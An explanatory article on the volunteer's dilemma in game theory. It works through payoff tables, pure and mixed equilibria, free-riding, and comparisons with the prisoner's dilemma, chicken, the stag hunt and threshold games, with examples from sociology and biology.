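# The Volunteer's Dilemma: Payoffs, Free-Riding and Where It Arises

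## Background: collective action, payoffs and equilibrium

The volunteer's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One person's sacrifice is enough to benefit a whole group, but everyone would prefer that someone else make it, and if nobody does, everyone loses. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Social scientists have since applied it to bystanders at an emergency and citizens deciding whether to vote, and biologists have applied it to animals that may give the alarm when a predator approaches.

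### The power cut

The usual illustration is a power cut. The lights go out across a whole neighbourhood, and the electricity company will send someone to mend the fault as long as at least one resident rings up to report it. Ringing up is a nuisance. One call is enough and a second changes nothing, so every household wants somebody to call and would rather it were somebody else. (The story comes from the writer William Poundstone, according to the entry *Volunteer's Dilemma* in an online dictionary of game theory.)

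Game theorists describe a situation like this in terms of *players*, *strategies* and *payoffs*. The players are whoever makes a decision, here the households. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do. Each household can either volunteer, by making the call, or hold back. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. Suppose having the lights back is worth 10 to each household, and the time and irritation of calling subtract 1. A household that calls gets 9, one that holds back while another calls gets 10, and if nobody calls, every household gets 0. The households choose separately, without knowing what the others have done.

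A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. If a neighbour is calling, a household's best response is not to call, which gives it 10 instead of 9. If no neighbour is calling, its best response is to call, which gives it 9 instead of 0. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do, so no household on this street has one.

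Whether a player has a dominant strategy can depend on the cost of volunteering. The online textbook publisher Runestone Academy pairs the power-cut question with one about a small mountain community, where someone must hike three miles through snow to notify the company. Residents who think having power is worth the hike still face the dilemma, though volunteering takes more effort. Residents who would rather go without power have a dominant strategy of staying at home, so they don't face the dilemma.

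A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Under the test given on the economics teaching site EconPort, an outcome is an equilibrium if no player would want to switch when given a last chance before reaching it.

On a street of fifty households, it is not an equilibrium for nobody to call, because any one household could raise its payoff from 0 to 9 by calling. Nor is it an equilibrium for two households to call, because each would do better by leaving the call to the other. It is an equilibrium for exactly one household to call, because that household would lose the lights if it didn't, and no other household has a reason to call as well. There are fifty equilibria of this kind, one for each possible caller, and every household prefers the forty-nine in which someone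 else calls. Nothing in the game determines which of the fifty will occur. Equilibrium means only that no household would want to change its choice once there, and does not explain how the street would reach that point.

Those fifty equilibria use *pure strategies*, or definite choices, with one household calling and the others not. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each choice, as if the household rolled a die to decide. Mixed strategies matter here because fifty households in identical circumstances have no obvious way to settle which one calls, so we also need to consider what happens if they all follow the same rule.

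Suppose each of two households calls with probability 0.9. A household that holds back gets 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 9. A household that calls gets 9 for certain. Both choices give the same average payoff, so neither household can do better by changing its odds, and the pair is in equilibrium. One time in a hundred, both hold back and the lights stay off. A household with no neighbour would also get 9 by making the call itself, so neither household gains on average from having a neighbour who might call.

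### Public goods and free-riding

Restored electricity is a *public good*, which Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. The company cannot mend the cable for the caller and leave the rest of the street dark. Olson added that a good is public only with respect to a particular group. A parade, for example, is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for spectators who must buy a seat in the stands to see it.

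*Free-riding* is enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing oneself. When one household calls and the street is lit, the other forty-nine are free-riding. Nobody is free-riding on a dark street, because there is no benefit to enjoy, even though the wish to free-ride is what left it dark. Garrett Cullity draws this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025) and treats both outcomes as forms of the same problem. That problem is one of a larger family, *collective action problems*, in which every member of a group would be better off if all did a certain thing than if none did, but conflicting interests threaten to leave them all worse off.

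Cullity also gives the usual reasoning of someone who decides not to contribute: if the others are producing the good, I will get it anyway, and if they are not, my contribution will not bring it about, so either way I am better off keeping my money. This is hard to fault on grounds of self-interest when the person is one taxpayer among millions. The second step fails in the power cut, because a single contribution there brings about the whole good, so a household that doesn't ring can only be betting that someone else will.

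### Where the game came from

David Hume observed in the *Treatise* (1739–40) that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project would end immediately if he failed to do his part. A thousand people would find it hard to agree on a plan and harder to carry it out, and each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

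Olson turned the observation into a general theory. He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it. Many social scientists had assumed they would, since each of them stood to gain. A worker in a large union gets the higher wage whether or not they pay dues, and one person's dues make no noticeable difference to what the union can achieve. So a self-interested worker keeps the money, even if they fully agree with the union's aims. Firms in a competitive market are in the same position. All would gain from a higher price, but no single firm gains by cutting its own output to raise it. Olson also cited the state as evidence, since it can draw on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture but still has to raise its money through compulsory taxes.

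Large groups would therefore need coercion, or some private reward for members who contribute. Small groups might need neither, because one member's share of the gain can be big enough to cover the entire cost, and that member will then provide the good alone if necessary. Even so, Olson thought small groups would usually provide too little, since whoever contributes gets only part of the benefit. He wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests."

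The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) disputed Olson's rule, citing empirical findings that pointed the other way. They thought the findings made sense because a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors, and they remarked that when theory and evidence conflict, the theory is usually at fault. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, list some large groups that manage very well. About 9.2 million people give blood in the United States each year, and more than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid work to the Linux operating system. Blood banks need many donors, however, so they resemble Olson's unions more than a street where one phone call is enough.

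The street is a puzzling case for Olson's theory. A household gains 10 from a call that costs 1, so it would benefit even if it had to make the call alone. This is as true on a street of two thousand households as on a street of two, because each home's benefit does not shrink when power reaches more homes. By Olson's test for small groups, somebody should make the call, but every household passes the test and they all know it. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) listed among the game's applications a "privileged group", Olson's term for a group in which some member would provide the good alone, with two or more such members.

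The volunteer's dilemma leads to a conclusion similar to Olson's for a different reason. In Olson's large groups, a contribution does too little for the person who makes it. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lone volunteer gains just as much by acting whatever the size of the group, but each member's hope that someone else will act grows with the group. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Every commuter who passes it could phone the authorities, and each can suppose that someone else already has. A larger group benefits more from a single volunteer, but its members are also more tempted to leave the job to someone else.

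Diekmann also had in mind a 1968 study by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Darley and Latané attributed this failure to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when more people could. Diekmann observed that diffusion of responsibility often leads to the game's worst outcome, in which nobody volunteers and everybody loses. In the game, however, each player's preference that someone else volunteer is enough to explain that outcome, without any assumption about how responsible the players feel.

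In *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, the biologist Marco Archetti (2009) credits Diekmann with the following example. A court sentences each of n people to ten years in prison unless at least one of them confesses. If anyone does, each confessor serves one year and the rest go free. Only one confession is needed, so if several people confess, the others serve a year for nothing. The prisoners have no way to agree on who should confess.

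If all ten prisoners stay silent, they serve a hundred years in total. One confession cuts the total to one year, but each prisoner would rather go free while someone else confesses. The payoffs are the same as in the power cut example. Measured in years saved from a ten-year sentence, a lone confessor saves 9, the others save 10, and if all stay silent, each saves 0.

Volunteering looks better in the prison example than it did in the street example. A prisoner who confesses serves exactly one year whatever the others do, while one who stays silent risks ten. Confessing is therefore the *maximin* strategy, the choice with the least bad worst case, and a cautious prisoner would choose it. But if all ten confess, they serve ten years between them when one would have been enough. Universal confession is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could have gone free by staying silent. In the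 mixed-strategy equilibrium, every prisoner confesses with the same well-chosen probability. Diekmann pointed out that this does no better on average than confessing for certain, since each prisoner can still expect to serve a year.

Diekmann also considered "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike should choose the rule that would be best if all of them followed it. This might resolve the dilemma, but it is not an equilibrium, because a player who expected the others to follow the rule would do better by not volunteering. Diekmann concluded that there is a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely before they choose.

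## The payoff structure, defined exactly

The power cut and the prison sentence are examples of the same game, which can be described with two numbers. U is the benefit to each player if at least one person volunteers, and K is the amount subtracted from each volunteer's payoff. In both examples, U is 10 and K is 1, if the prisoners' payoffs are measured in years saved.

### The rules

The game has n players, with n at least 2. Each player either volunteers or holds back, and they all choose at once, without knowing what the others are doing. A volunteer gets U − K whatever the others do. A player who holds back gets U if anyone volunteers and 0 if nobody does. K is more than 0 and less than U.

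| | No other player volunteers | At least one other player volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | U − K | U − K |
| Hold back | 0 | U |

Two columns are enough, because a player who holds back does equally well whether one of the others volunteers or thirty do.

A player's best choice depends on whether anyone else volunteers. If somebody else does, holding back is better by K. If nobody else does, volunteering is better by U − K. Both differences are positive because K lies between 0 and U, so neither choice is dominant. If K were 0, volunteering would never be worse than holding back. If K were negative, perhaps because a resident enjoys making the call, volunteering would be dominant. If K were above U, holding back would be dominant, as it is for the mountain residents who would rather go without power than make the hike.

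It also matters that the players choose at the same time. If the households decided one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones had done, the last would call if nobody else had, since 9 is better than 0. Every earlier household could work this out and leave the call to the last one, so there would be no risk of the street staying dark.

In the top row of the table, a volunteer's payoff is the same in both cells. This assumes that the volunteer's act always works, that a second volunteer adds nothing to the benefit, and that each volunteer bears the full cost however many there are. Real situations can violate any of these assumptions. A phone call may fail to get through, so a second call can improve the chance that one does, and several volunteers can sometimes split the cost. Diekmann describes the benefit as a "step-level" good, meaning that the first contribution produces the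 full benefit and later ones add nothing.

Psychologists often write the same table in letters borrowed from research on other games. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) call the payoff for holding back while another volunteers T, for temptation. The volunteer's payoff is R, for reward, and the payoff when nobody acts is P, for penalty. The game requires T > R > P. In the notation used here, T is U, R is U − K and P is 0. The ranking alone implies that no strategy is dominant and that the pure-strategy equilibria have exactly one volunteer. Calculating a mixed-strategy equilibrium also requires the sizes of the gaps between the payoffs.

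### The same game in other numbers

Introductions to the game often use a quite different table. In *Formal Methods for An Iterated Volunteer's Dilemma* (2020), for instance, a player gets 0 for volunteering, 1 for holding back while somebody else volunteers, and −10 if nobody does. This table has no obvious U or K, and the volunteer seems to get nothing.

Adding 10 to every payoff gives 10 for volunteering, 11 for holding back while another acts, and 0 for group failure. So this is the volunteer's dilemma with U = 11 and K = 1.

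Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change players' choices, because those depend only on the differences between payoffs. Holding back still beats volunteering by 1 when someone else acts, and volunteering still beats holding back by 10 when nobody else does. A player who is unsure what the others will do compares average payoffs, and adding 10 to every payoff adds 10 to every average. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change choices either, since it only changes the units.

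The version with a zero for volunteering is easy to misread. If somebody else volunteers, holding back is better by 1. If nobody else does, the choice is between 0 and −10, so volunteering is better by 10. *Formal Methods* has the players leaning towards holding back because 1 is more than 0, but that comparison covers only the first case.

The game therefore has the same structure whether volunteering produces a benefit or prevents a harm. In Archetti's version, animals spot a predator, and one alarm call is enough to drive it off. An animal that keeps quiet while another calls gets a payoff of 1. A caller incurs a cost c and gets 1 − c. If nobody calls, each animal suffers damage a and gets 1 − a, where a is greater than c. Subtracting 1 − a from all three payoffs gives a, a − c and 0, so the damage a is U and the cost c is K. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's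 dilemmas* (2013) makes the same observation about a wider class of games, in which the group may need more than one volunteer.

This applies to payoffs, not to amounts of money. A payoff counts everything a player cares about, and someone may mind losing ten pounds more than they would enjoy winning ten. The loss and the win would then have different values of U, so the two situations would be different volunteer's dilemmas.

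Removing the constant and the units leaves only the cost ratio, K divided by U, which varies a great deal between published versions of the game. Krueger and colleagues asked 250 students at a Swiss university to imagine that a volunteer would receive one electric shock. A student who held back would receive none if the other person volunteered, and both would receive two if neither did. In a classroom game from Runestone Academy, students write down "1 point" or "5 points". If at least one student writes 1, everyone gets the number they wrote, and otherwise everyone gets 0. *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation among language models, uses three players and four cost ratios, from one eighth to seven eighths.

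| Version | Volunteer | Hold back, another volunteers | Nobody volunteers | U | K | K/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with −10 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Power cut | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Prison sentence, in years | −1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| *Coopshift*, one of four versions | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Electric shocks | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Classroom points | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

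Each payoff in the power cut is 10 higher than its counterpart in the prison sentence, so U, K and the cost ratio are the same in both. A volunteer suffers one unit of something unpleasant in both the electric shocks and the prison sentence, but the cost ratio is five times as high for the shocks because the shared punishment is much lighter.

### What the group gets

With m volunteers, where m is at least 1, the players' payoffs add up to nU − mK. With none, they add up to 0. The total is highest when m is 1, because each further volunteer lowers it by K without adding any benefit. On the street of fifty households, one call gives a total of 499, two calls give 498, fifty calls give 450, and no call gives 0.

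The conclusion doesn't depend on adding up different people's payoffs, which is debatable. If two households are calling, one of them could stop and gain 1 without leaving anyone worse off. If nobody is calling, one household could start, and every household would gain, including the caller. Having a single caller is the only outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

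Having too few volunteers is worse than having too many. If nobody volunteers, the total payoff is nU − K below the best possible, while one unnecessary volunteer leaves it only K below. In the street example, those losses are 499 and 1. Even if every player volunteers, the total is n(U − K), which is always more than the 0 they get if nobody does. If the people on the street can't coordinate, they would do far better with a rule that everybody calls than with a rule that nobody does.

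The loss from excess volunteering is closer to the loss from having no volunteer when K is nearly as large as U. If two students play the classroom game, their combined payoff is 6 points with one volunteer, 2 with two and 0 with none. An unnecessary volunteer therefore lowers the pair's total by 4 points, and having no volunteer lowers it by 6. In a class of twenty, the total is 96 with one volunteer, 20 if everyone volunteers and 0 if no one does. "Everybody should volunteer" is therefore poor advice in this game, though it is tolerable when volunteering means making a phone call.

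The number of volunteers is a bad measure of how well a group has done. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports an experiment that put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one member of each group a chance to steal 50 units of money from each of the others. Any one of the three victims could then get everybody's money back by paying a cost. In one version the cost was 25, so the victims were in a volunteer's dilemma with U = 50 and K = 25. At least one victim paid after 73% of thefts, but exactly one paid after only 50%. After the other 23%, two or three victims paid when one payment would have been enough.

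### Small sacrifices and large ones

K has to be smaller than U, but it may be only just smaller. *Formal Methods* describes the volunteer as making "a small sacrifice", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an action taken "at a small cost", but the definition doesn't require the cost to be small. A student who volunteers in the classroom game gives up four of the five points on offer, and the highest cost in *Coopshift* is seven eighths of the benefit. In one of Diekmann's experiments, some students would have had to give up 80 points out of 100 to volunteer, though their partners could do it for less. A year in prison is also a large sacrifice, and is modest only compared with the alternative of ten years.

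Since K is less than U, a volunteer always gives up less than one nth of nU, the group's total benefit. In a group of fifty, that is less than 2% of what the group gains. This may be what people mean when they call the sacrifice small, but a volunteer has to weigh K against a single U, and K can be nearly as large as U. The ratio K/U determines how often players volunteer in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, so someone who pictured only small sacrifices would expect far more volunteers than the game predicts when K is large.

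### The soldier and the grenade

Krueger, Heck and Wagner, in *Egocentrism in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, illustrate the dilemma "in its starkest form" with a grenade that lands in a trench where soldiers have no time to run. They all die if everyone freezes or if everyone jumps on the grenade. The best result is for exactly one soldier to sacrifice his life by jumping on it. The example goes back to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Futility Closet's *One for All?* (2016) quotes a 1988 paper in which Rapoport recalled that a US infantry manual from the Second World War told soldiers to wrap themselves around the grenade to save the others.

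If a soldier cares only about staying alive, K equals U in the grenade case, rather than being less than U. With life scored as 1 and death as 0, holding back while a comrade covers the grenade gives U = 1, and covering it gives U − K = 0, so K is also 1.

So the grenade story falls just outside the definition. A household that expects nobody else to call has a reason to call, but a soldier who expects nobody else to cover the grenade has no reason to do it, since death is certain either way. Holding back is never worse for this soldier and is sometimes better. Everybody freezing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which it never is in a volunteer's dilemma.

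A teaching page from Stanford has a version with James Bond and two others in separate soundproof cells. Poison gas will kill all three in an hour unless at least one pushes a button. Whoever pushes it dies immediately and the others go free. The page calls this a volunteer's dilemma, but a prisoner who cares only about surviving has no reason to push the button, since he would die immediately instead of living at least another hour.

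Either story becomes a volunteer's dilemma if the volunteer gains something by acting when nobody else will, such as a chance of survival. John Carmichael, a British soldier in the First World War, put his steel helmet over a grenade, stood on the helmet and lived. If covering a grenade gave a soldier one chance in ten of living, and freezing gave none, K would be 0.9 and U − K would be 0.1. The cost would be enormous, but the situation would still meet the definition because U − K is positive.

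The other possibility is that the soldier cares about the others. Suppose there are five soldiers in the trench, and each values a comrade's life at a quarter of their own. If nobody else will cover the grenade, covering it saves four comrades, which is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1, against 0 if everyone freezes, so acting is better by 1. If a comrade is already covering it, a second sacrifice saves nobody and loses the soldier's own life, worth 1, so holding back is better by 1. These differences correspond to U − K and K, so the soldier has the same incentives as a player with U = 2 and K = 1, the numbers in the electric-shock game.

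The usual version of the grenade story assumes some such motive. Without it, the soldiers face little dilemma, and each has reason to hope that a braver or kinder comrade will volunteer.

### When the cost is above the benefit

In April 1967, George Ingalls, an American soldier in Vietnam, threw himself on a grenade and was killed, though he could have jumped clear. Covering the grenade is against the self-interest of a soldier who can escape, whatever the others do, so K is greater than U and holding back is the dominant strategy.

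Diekmann and Przepiorka call a game of this kind the "missing hero dilemma". The group still faces a dilemma because K can be more than one person's benefit but much less than the group's total. The researchers tested this by raising the cost of recovering the money from 25 units to 55. A victim who paid would get back 50 and be 5 units worse off than if nobody had acted, but that payment would recover 150 for the three victims together. If all of them cared only about their own money, nobody would pay.

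At least one victim paid after 44% of thefts. Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute this to a taste for punishing thieves, though a wish to help the other two victims would also fit. Either way, some victims were getting something besides money. If that was worth more than 5 units to them, U was above K once everything they cared about was counted, and they were in a volunteer's dilemma after all. An experimenter can fix the money at stake but not what else matters to the players, so the same instructions can put one person in a volunteer's dilemma and another in a missing hero dilemma.

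Some possible volunteers gain nothing from the good. A motorist driving through the street during the power cut could ring the electricity company as easily as any resident, but will be miles away when the lights come back. Calling gives the motorist −K and driving on gives 0, whatever the residents do. Only the residents are therefore in a volunteer's dilemma, and a motorist who calls anyway is being generous.

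Archetti's extreme case of volunteering in nature, the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, is harder to classify. When its cells starve, they gather into a stalk, which dies, and a ball of spores, which reproduce. There has to be a stalk, but every cell would do better as a spore and leave the sacrifice to others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The case doesn't meet two of the conditions in the definition, though. Counting only its own offspring, a stalk cell gains nothing, much like the soldier who is certain to die, and one cell is not enough to make a stalk.

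The same question arises about witnesses to an accident, whom Krueger, Heck and Wagner also treat as players in a volunteer's dilemma. The victim benefits directly from a rescue but isn't one of the players. A witness has a U only if they care what happens to the victim, and care enough that they would rather bear K than see nobody help.

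## How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and threshold games

In the volunteer's dilemma, a player does best to volunteer if nobody else will and to hold back if somebody else will. Changing either part of that rule produces a different game.

### The prisoner's dilemma and linear public goods

In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint silence to joint confession. (Diekmann's prison example also involves confessing, but there the confessor makes the sacrifice. Here the confessor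 betrays a partner.)

The same structure can arise when two neighbours share an unlit lane and each can pay 6 for a lamp whose light is worth 5 to each of them.

| | Neighbour pays | Neighbour holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | −1 |
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 1 in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. Two self-interested neighbours will leave the lane dark, though both would be better off if both bought lamps. Each lamp costs its buyer more than the buyer's own share of the light is worth. In the power cut, by contrast, a lone caller gains far more than the call costs.

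The version of the prisoner's dilemma for larger groups is the linear public goods game, in which every contribution adds the same amount to the benefit. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, describes four farmers deciding whether to help pay for irrigation. When the other three contribute, a farmer gets 22 by contributing and 24 by not contributing. These payoffs imply that each contribution costs 10 and is worth 8 to every farmer, and the rest of the table can be calculated from those two values.

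| Other farmers who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −2 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Hold back | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Contributing lowers a farmer's own payoff by 2, however many others contribute, but raises the group's total payoff by 22. Experimenters usually run the game with money. In an example from *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, four players can put dollars into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally, so a giver gets back 50 cents of each dollar. In general, if there are n players and the experimenter multiplies the pot by r, a giver gets back r/n of each dollar, so holding back is dominant whenever r is less than n.

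Linear games can also be split into two-player games. A farmer who contributes loses 2 and gives 8 to each of three others, which is the same as making three separate gifts of 8 and losing 2/3 for each. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) states the general rule that a linear game among n players is equivalent to each of them playing n − 1 two-player games, at least when the population has no structure that keeps some members apart. The volunteer's dilemma can't be split this way because the value of one call depends on whether anyone else has called.

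### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. Biologists call the game hawk–dove, and researchers who study cooperation usually call it the snowdrift game. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes two people whose way home is blocked by snow. Either can get out and shovel, and if both do, they halve the work. The table below shows the payoffs when getting home is worth 10 and clearing the snow costs 2.

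| | Other person shovels | Other person stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 9 | 8 |
| Stay in the car | 10 | 0 |

As in the volunteer's dilemma, the best reply is to shovel if the other person won't and stay put if they will. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, note that this game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the best reply to a partner who doesn't help. If shovelling cost 2 whether or not the other person helped, the top row would be 8 and 8, and the game would be a two-player volunteer's dilemma. Archetti treats this game and the volunteer's dilemma as equivalent. However, sharing the cost slightly raises the probability that each person shovels in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, from 0.8 to 0.89.

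With more than two players, the volunteer's dilemma is no longer equivalent to a set of two-player games of chicken. Suppose five people each play a two-player volunteer's dilemma with each of the other four, with U = 10 and K = 2, and must make the same choice every time. A volunteer gets 8 from each game, or 32 in total. Someone who holds back gets 10 for each other person who volunteers, or 30 if three do and 40 if all four do. In equilibrium, four people volunteer and one holds back. If the five are instead stuck behind a single snowdrift that any one of them can clear, only one volunteers in a pure-strategy equilibrium, because one act serves everyone and each person can rely on any of the other four.

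### The stag hunt and the minimum-effort game

Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter does best to match the other. There are two equilibria in pure strategies, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but doubt about the other's choice can keep them from it. In the volunteer's dilemma, households in a power cut want to do the opposite of their neighbours, and they disagree about which equilibrium is best. A partner's promise to hunt stag therefore gives a hunter good reason to do the same, whereas a neighbour's promise to ring the electricity company gives a household good reason not to.

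The minimum-effort game extends the stag hunt to larger groups and several levels of effort. For example, each family on an island builds a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Each unit of effort lowers a family's own payoff by 1, and each unit of the lowest effort on the island raises everyone's payoff by 2.

| Lowest effort among the other families | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
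| Own effort 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Own effort 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Own effort 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

A family does best by matching the least hard-working of the others, so the best payoff in each column is on the diagonal. One lazy family is enough to flood the island, whereas one conscientious household can bring back the lights on the street, because that benefit depends on the highest effort anyone makes.

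### When the group needs more than one volunteer

Many tasks need several people but not everyone. In a *threshold game*, every player gets U if at least k players volunteer, and each volunteer loses K even if too few turn up. The volunteer's dilemma is the case k = 1, though some writers use that name for any such game, and others call it a "teamwork dilemma" when k is above 1. For example, if it takes three people to move a tree that has fallen across the street, and U = 10 and K = 2, each volunteer ends up with 8 if at least three people turn up and −2 if fewer do.

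| Other volunteers | 0 or 1 | Exactly 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a threshold game, contributing is the better choice only when the group is exactly one contributor short. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020) explain in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* that a player loses by contributing when too few others do, because the good isn't produced, and also when enough others do, because it would be produced anyway. So a neighbour who doesn't come out to help move a fallen tree may be hoping for a free ride or may expect too few people to come, and an onlooker can't tell which. In the volunteer's dilemma, nobody has reason to give up, because one volunteer is always enough. In the threshold game, news that plenty of people are coming would encourage the neighbour who had given up but give the free-rider another reason to stay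 in.

A player is *pivotal* when their own choice decides whether the group gets the benefit, which in a threshold game happens when exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy. If everyone volunteers with probability p and holds back with probability q = 1 − p, players are willing to mix only when the chance of being pivotal equals the cost ratio:

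C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × q^(n−k) = K/U

C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 volunteers from the n − 1 other players. Nöldeke and Peña illustrate the condition with four players, a threshold of two and a cost ratio of 0.2. The condition is then 3pq² = 0.2, which holds when p is about 0.08 or 0.69. A third equilibrium is that nobody volunteers. This is always an equilibrium when k is more than 1, because a lone volunteer would bear the cost without meeting the threshold. It is never an equilibrium in the volunteer's dilemma.

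Of the three equilibria, only p = 0 and p = 0.69 are stable. If players volunteer slightly more often than 0.08, the chance of being pivotal rises above the cost ratio, so volunteering gives the higher payoff and p rises towards 0.69. If they volunteer slightly less often, p falls to zero. At 0.69, the group gets at least two volunteers about 91% of the time. The chance of being pivotal never exceeds 0.44 in this example, so if the cost ratio were higher than that, the only symmetric equilibrium would be for nobody to volunteer. Nöldeke and Peña also proved that, when k is fixed and above 1, adding players lowers both the average payoff and the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium.

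At the other extreme, when k equals n, the group needs everyone to volunteer. Each player should then volunteer if all the others will, as in the stag hunt. Threshold games therefore range from one in which players want to act differently from each other (k = 1) to one in which they want to act alike (k = n).

Archetti calculated the equilibrium for groups of twenty at different values of k and found that failure is most likely when k is intermediate. (Archetti labels this outcome "nobody volunteers", but the formula counts every case with fewer than k volunteers.) This follows from the condition above, because when about half the players volunteer, the exact number varies a lot, so a player is seldom pivotal. With n = 20 and k = 10, the chance of being pivotal is at most about 0.18 for any p.

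With a cost ratio of 0.2, a group of twenty fails about 18% of the time if one volunteer is enough. If it needs nineteen, it fails only about 3% of the time in its best mixed equilibrium, because each player knows the group would probably fail without them. For any threshold from 7 to 14, the only symmetric equilibrium is that nobody volunteers, so the group always fails. Archetti found that a small change in cost can drastically change a group's chances. An election is also a threshold game, with a threshold that depends on how many people vote for the other side.

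### Games that players can leave

Some research on "volunteering" concerns a different choice. In the *voluntary* public goods game of Hauert and colleagues (2002), a player can contribute, hold back, or stay out of the game and take a small fixed payoff. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, describe how the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. Free-riders spread among contributors until staying out pays better than playing. As players leave, the remaining groups shrink until the multiplier r is greater than the group size n, and contributing pays again. A volunteer in this literature is someone who agrees to take part, and may then contribute nothing. Residents of a dark street can't stay out in this way, because the street is dark for them whether or not they take part.

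### Are many prisoner's dilemmas really volunteer's dilemmas?

Archetti rightly called it "misleading" to equate social dilemmas with the prisoner's dilemma, since no choice is dominant in the volunteer's dilemma or the stag hunt. Archetti and Scheuring go further, arguing that linear public goods are a special case that hardly ever occurs in nature, where a benefit typically rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as contributions increase. They model such benefits with an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line at one extreme and a threshold at the other. Unless the curve is nearly straight, its stable mixed equilibrium is close to that of a threshold game, so they conclude that threshold games, which they call volunteer's dilemmas, are a good approximation to many social dilemmas. In an evolutionary model, contributors and free-riders coexist at a mixed equilibrium, whereas biologists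 who assume a linear game have to explain contributors in some other way, such as kinship or repeated meetings.

Archetti and colleagues went further in 2020, writing that the assumption of linearity is "never true in biology". But the same article lists whether any biological public good is linear as an open question, which is the safer position.

Which game is being played depends on how much a single contribution adds to the contributor's own benefit, compared with K, at each possible number of other contributors, not just on whether the curve bends. If it always adds less than K, holding back is dominant, however strongly the curve bends. Archetti and Scheuring report this result from a 1991 paper by the biologist Uzi Motro. Olson's large union probably fits this case. If a contribution adds more than K when nobody else contributes and less than K once somebody has, the players want to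 act differently from one another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If it adds more than K only when a certain number of others contribute, they face something like the fallen tree.

Deciding which game fits a case therefore takes two measurements, the benefit curve and the cost, and researchers often have only one. For wolves hunting elk, Archetti and colleagues fitted a curve to data on how the chance of a kill changes with the number of wolves taking part. They had not measured what hunting costs a wolf, so they tried different values and found three possible outcomes. If the cost, on the same scale as the chance of a kill, is above about 0.2, hunting together dies out. Between about 0.08 and 0.2, hunters and free-riders can coexist, but only if there are enough hunters to begin with. Below 0.08, hunters can spread even when they are rare.

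Biologists have disagreed about which game describes sugar-sharing in yeast. Some yeast cells make invertase, an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell, where other cells can eat them. Greig and Travisano (2004) described this as a prisoner's dilemma. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) described it as a snowdrift game, after finding that producers and non-producers usually ended up coexisting. Archetti and Scheuring objected to both labels because yeast cells share their sugar with a whole neighbourhood, not in pairs.

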